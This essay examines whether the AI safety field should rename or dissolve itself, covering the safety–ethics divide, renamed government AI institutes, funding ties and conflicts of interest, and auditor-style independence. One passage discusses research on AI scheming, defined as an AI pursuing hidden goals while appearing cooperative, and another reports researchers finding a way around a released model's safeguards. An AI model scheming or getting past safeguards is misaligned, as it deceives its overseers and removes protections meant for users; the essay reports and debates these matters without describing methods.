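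Some of the differences are real, though. For Bristow and colleagues, the most important is how likely each group thinks it is that someone will build an uncontrollable AI. Alignment researchers generally expect this to become possible eventually, while ethics researchers think the chance is negligible for the foreseeable future, so they disagree about how urgent the problem is, who should get funding, and whether the other side is arguing in good faith. They also differ in values. Alignment researchers tend to count everyone equally, including future generations, whereas ethics researchers give priority to people who already bear the heaviest burdens.

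Researchers in AI safety and AI ethics can hold overlapping opinions and still rarely work together. *Mind the Gap!* examined co-authorship in 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. More than 80 per cent of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics, and about 5 per cent of the papers supplied more than 85 per cent of the links between the two groups. The first figure is hard to interpret without knowing the size of each group. If people chose partners at random, half of all pairs would be within one group if the groups were equal in size, but 82 per cent would be if one group had nine tenths of the researchers, even though nobody was avoiding the other group. The second figure is more worrying because the connection could largely disappear if a few people changed jobs.

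Bristow and colleagues explain that such people matter because research on political conflict suggests people are more likely to listen to the other side when someone on their own side vouches for it. As people sort themselves into camps, fewer can do this.

Dropping the name "AI safety" might not bring the two groups together, since they would still disagree about whether an uncontrollable AI is likely. But the name does some harm. Bristow and colleagues say that using "safety" only for extinction implies that biased policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects. One reader of Transformer drew the same boundary to decide whose interests the movement should represent, asking why unemployed people deserved more of a voice in AI safety advocacy when unemployment was a problem of governance. Under Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition, unemployment would be a safety matter too.

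### New names on the door

Governments have already dropped the word "safety" from the name of their international AI summits. The first, at Bletchley Park in 2023, was the AI Safety Summit. Its successors were the AI Seoul Summit, the AI Action Summit in Paris and the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. In Paris, the American vice-president, JD Vance, said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI and not about its safety.

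In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The government said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. In June, the US Department of Commerce turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation.

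When it was called Open Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving had a programme on potential risks from advanced AI. Its newer phrase, "navigating transformative AI", would cover every problem on MacAskill's list, including those that don't involve misaligned AI. Of all these changes, this one comes closest to the idea that AI safety should dissolve into the wider AI transition. The governments seem to have had other reasons for their changes, since they were moving towards security and economic growth.

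Leicht, in *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, explains why the word "safety" became a political liability. In 2023, politicians knew they didn't understand AI and were grateful to anyone who could explain it. Safety advocates offered both an explanation and policy recommendations, and Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, responded by setting up an institute and hosting a summit. Politicians now believe they understand AI, and many in Washington associate safety with the Biden administration. Advocates also lack public pressure to support them, because although people tell pollsters they favour safety regulation, hardly anyone ranks it among the issues they care about most.

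Leicht argues that the name "AI security" would not solve this. He imagines the head of an AI safety group returning to Congress as the head of an AI security group, with the same recommendations, and being unable to say what has changed. He says a new name can advertise a new agenda, but the agenda has to come first, and he asks which of their 2023 policies the advocates are willing to give up. One of his readers replied that the two words mean different things. The reader said that safety is about the harm we might do to others, that security is about the harm that might come to us, and that only security will persuade states to cooperate.

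The British change passes Leicht's test, because the government removed some subjects from the institute's agenda and put more emphasis on others. Much of the work continued, though, and the renamed institute produced both the simulated supply-chain attacks and the persuasion experiments described earlier. Transformer's *The many contradictions of Jensen Huang* reports that, according to Britain's AI minister, the institute will also help direct the country's $675 million Sovereign AI fund. The institute's expertise should improve the investments. But it also tests companies' models for dangers, and it may find it harder to be blunt about a technology in which it helps the government invest.

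The American institute, CAISI, also kept testing models. In June 2026, Transformer's *Is Fable the wakeup call DC needed?* reported that CAISI and the Department of Commerce had tested Anthropic's model Fable before its release and had not told the company to hold it back. Soon afterwards, Amazon researchers reported a way around its safeguards. The White House reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw the model, then imposed export controls on it. It was unclear whether CAISI had any part in drafting the standards that the two sides went on to discuss.

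These cases suggest that technical work can continue after an institution drops "safety" from its name, at least while the government still wants it done. Peripheral subjects are more at risk. People who had hoped that Britain's institute would concentrate on biased hiring tools had less reason to hope so after it was renamed, though this was because of the government policy that the new name reflected.

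### A small world

Transformer's main complaint about the community is that the same people fund the research, do it and judge it. One example of these close connections is METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do. Its founder and several of its researchers came from leading AI companies. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Christiano, had worked at OpenAI. Christiano later became head of safety at CAISI, and is married to an adviser at Coefficient Giving. Transformer's sources generally thought that people handled such conflicts of interest in good faith, but outsiders cannot check this. A researcher who criticises a colleague's work may also be criticising a friend's employer, a funder's favourite project or both.

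A small research community's shared beliefs can affect its results. Critics of research on scheming, in which an AI pursues hidden goals while appearing to cooperate, compare it to the study of language in apes about fifty years ago. Researchers then believed they had taught chimpanzees to talk in signs, but one of them, Herbert Terrace, reviewed his own video recordings and found that his chimpanzee had mostly been copying its teachers. The critics point out that most papers on scheming were written by a small, overlapping group of authors who already expected dangerous AI to arrive soon. The critics want stricter standards of evidence because they take the danger seriously.

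Another risk is that researchers follow fashion. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has called the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability (studying models part by part) "misguided", and attributes it to the opinions of Anthropic's leaders and of grantmakers. Academics who study language models complain that newcomers to the area don't read the existing literature and so rediscover old methods. But Google DeepMind has since pulled back from some of this work, so even a small community can change its mind.

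In *What just happened?*, Ngo adds that the community was afraid to criticise powerful people in public, and so gave Altman, and to a lesser extent Amodei, the benefit of the doubt for years. While writing, Ngo found that he had strongly downvoted an old post by Adam Shimi about the lack of criticism of AI companies. He thinks he had been afraid that the community would alienate OpenAI. Ngo still believes that alignment researchers think about their effect on the world more earnestly than any other group of their size, but he faults them for failing to hold one another to account.

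Ngo's worry is now about Anthropic. In a forum comment, he describes the company as the implicit centre of effective altruism in culture, money and leadership, and thinks the rest of the movement may end up mainly as a recruiting pipeline for it. He has also said that the community made "taking AGI seriously" a condition of being a good person. That makes it easy for a company building AGI to recruit idealists, because the company clearly meets this condition.

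Companies benefit from the name in another way. Transformer notes that, unlike tobacco firms, which denied that their product was dangerous, AI companies announce the danger and offer their own safety research as a reason to let them continue. A former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company had a much lower bar for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about the downsides. If that is right, the company gets credit for all of its safety research, while the public sees only the parts the company chose to show.

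Most of these faults would remain after a change of name. If everyone in the community began to say "transformative AI" tomorrow, they would still have the same friends and funders, and a company could advertise its work on the transition as easily as its work on safety. The remedy for insularity is to bring in outsiders, which the community could do under any name, for example by sending papers to hostile reviewers and accepting money from donors with other opinions.

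### People whose job is to object

Giving up the institutions as well as the name would be a much larger change. Suppose a company closes its safety team and moves each member to a group that builds products. Everyone is now responsible for safety, and the engineers work alongside a safety expert. But nobody has the job of arguing against a launch, and each expert's manager and colleagues want to ship the product.

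A company's accountants and its outside auditors have much the same training and look at the same books, but auditors form a separate profession because somebody has to be free to say that the books are wrong. Similarly, even if safety research uses the same methods as other AI research, that is a poor reason to merge the two, because the case for keeping them apart depends more on who the researchers answer to than on their expertise.

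Auditing also shows that being a separate profession does not guarantee independence. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million from auditing the energy company Enron in 2000 and about $27 million from other work for it. Enron collapsed the following year amid a huge accounting fraud that Andersen had failed to expose. AI safety may have a similar weakness, because many of its researchers work for the companies they would have to criticise, and others hope to. The community is therefore insular like a separate profession, but has only part of the independence that would justify its insularity.

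Dissolving the field into universities would help with some of this. Academics are freer than company employees to publish bad news, and Saphra says that students are now eager to study safety. But training a leading model in 2025 took more than 100,000 specialised chips and hundreds of millions of dollars, which no computer science department has. The average doctoral stipend is about a fifth of the median technical salary at OpenAI. Without money reserved for safety, many of these students would probably work on whatever the companies wanted. Non-profits such as Apollo and Redwood Research exist partly to give them an alternative.

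The forum post *pragmatisation the way forward* responds to Ngo, who wants better norms, by arguing that a better-behaved community will achieve little if nobody with power is listening. It proposes instead to split the field into an intellectual arm that does the research, a political arm that promotes the results to legislators, and a capital arm that works with investors and insurers. The intellectual arm would have authority over the other two. People from the nuclear industry, epidemiology and financial regulation would contribute what they know about catastrophes.

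Much of this is sensible, and specialists in financial crises probably know things that AI researchers don't. The last condition is the hardest to meet. In Ngo's history, researchers supplied the arguments, and companies with money decided which ones to act on. Unless the intellectual arm gets its money elsewhere, it is in a poor position to give the capital arm orders.

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* argues that the field may need a much broader base to achieve its goals. A broader base would answer Leicht's point that politicians feel no pressure from voters, but it would also change what the movement is about. People who join because they fear for their jobs or their children will expect it to work on those problems, and some existing members will say, as Transformer's reader did, that this isn't safety. The movement could become much more powerful by accepting these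 newcomers, but its technical researchers would have to persuade them to keep funding work on dangers that most of them have never seen.
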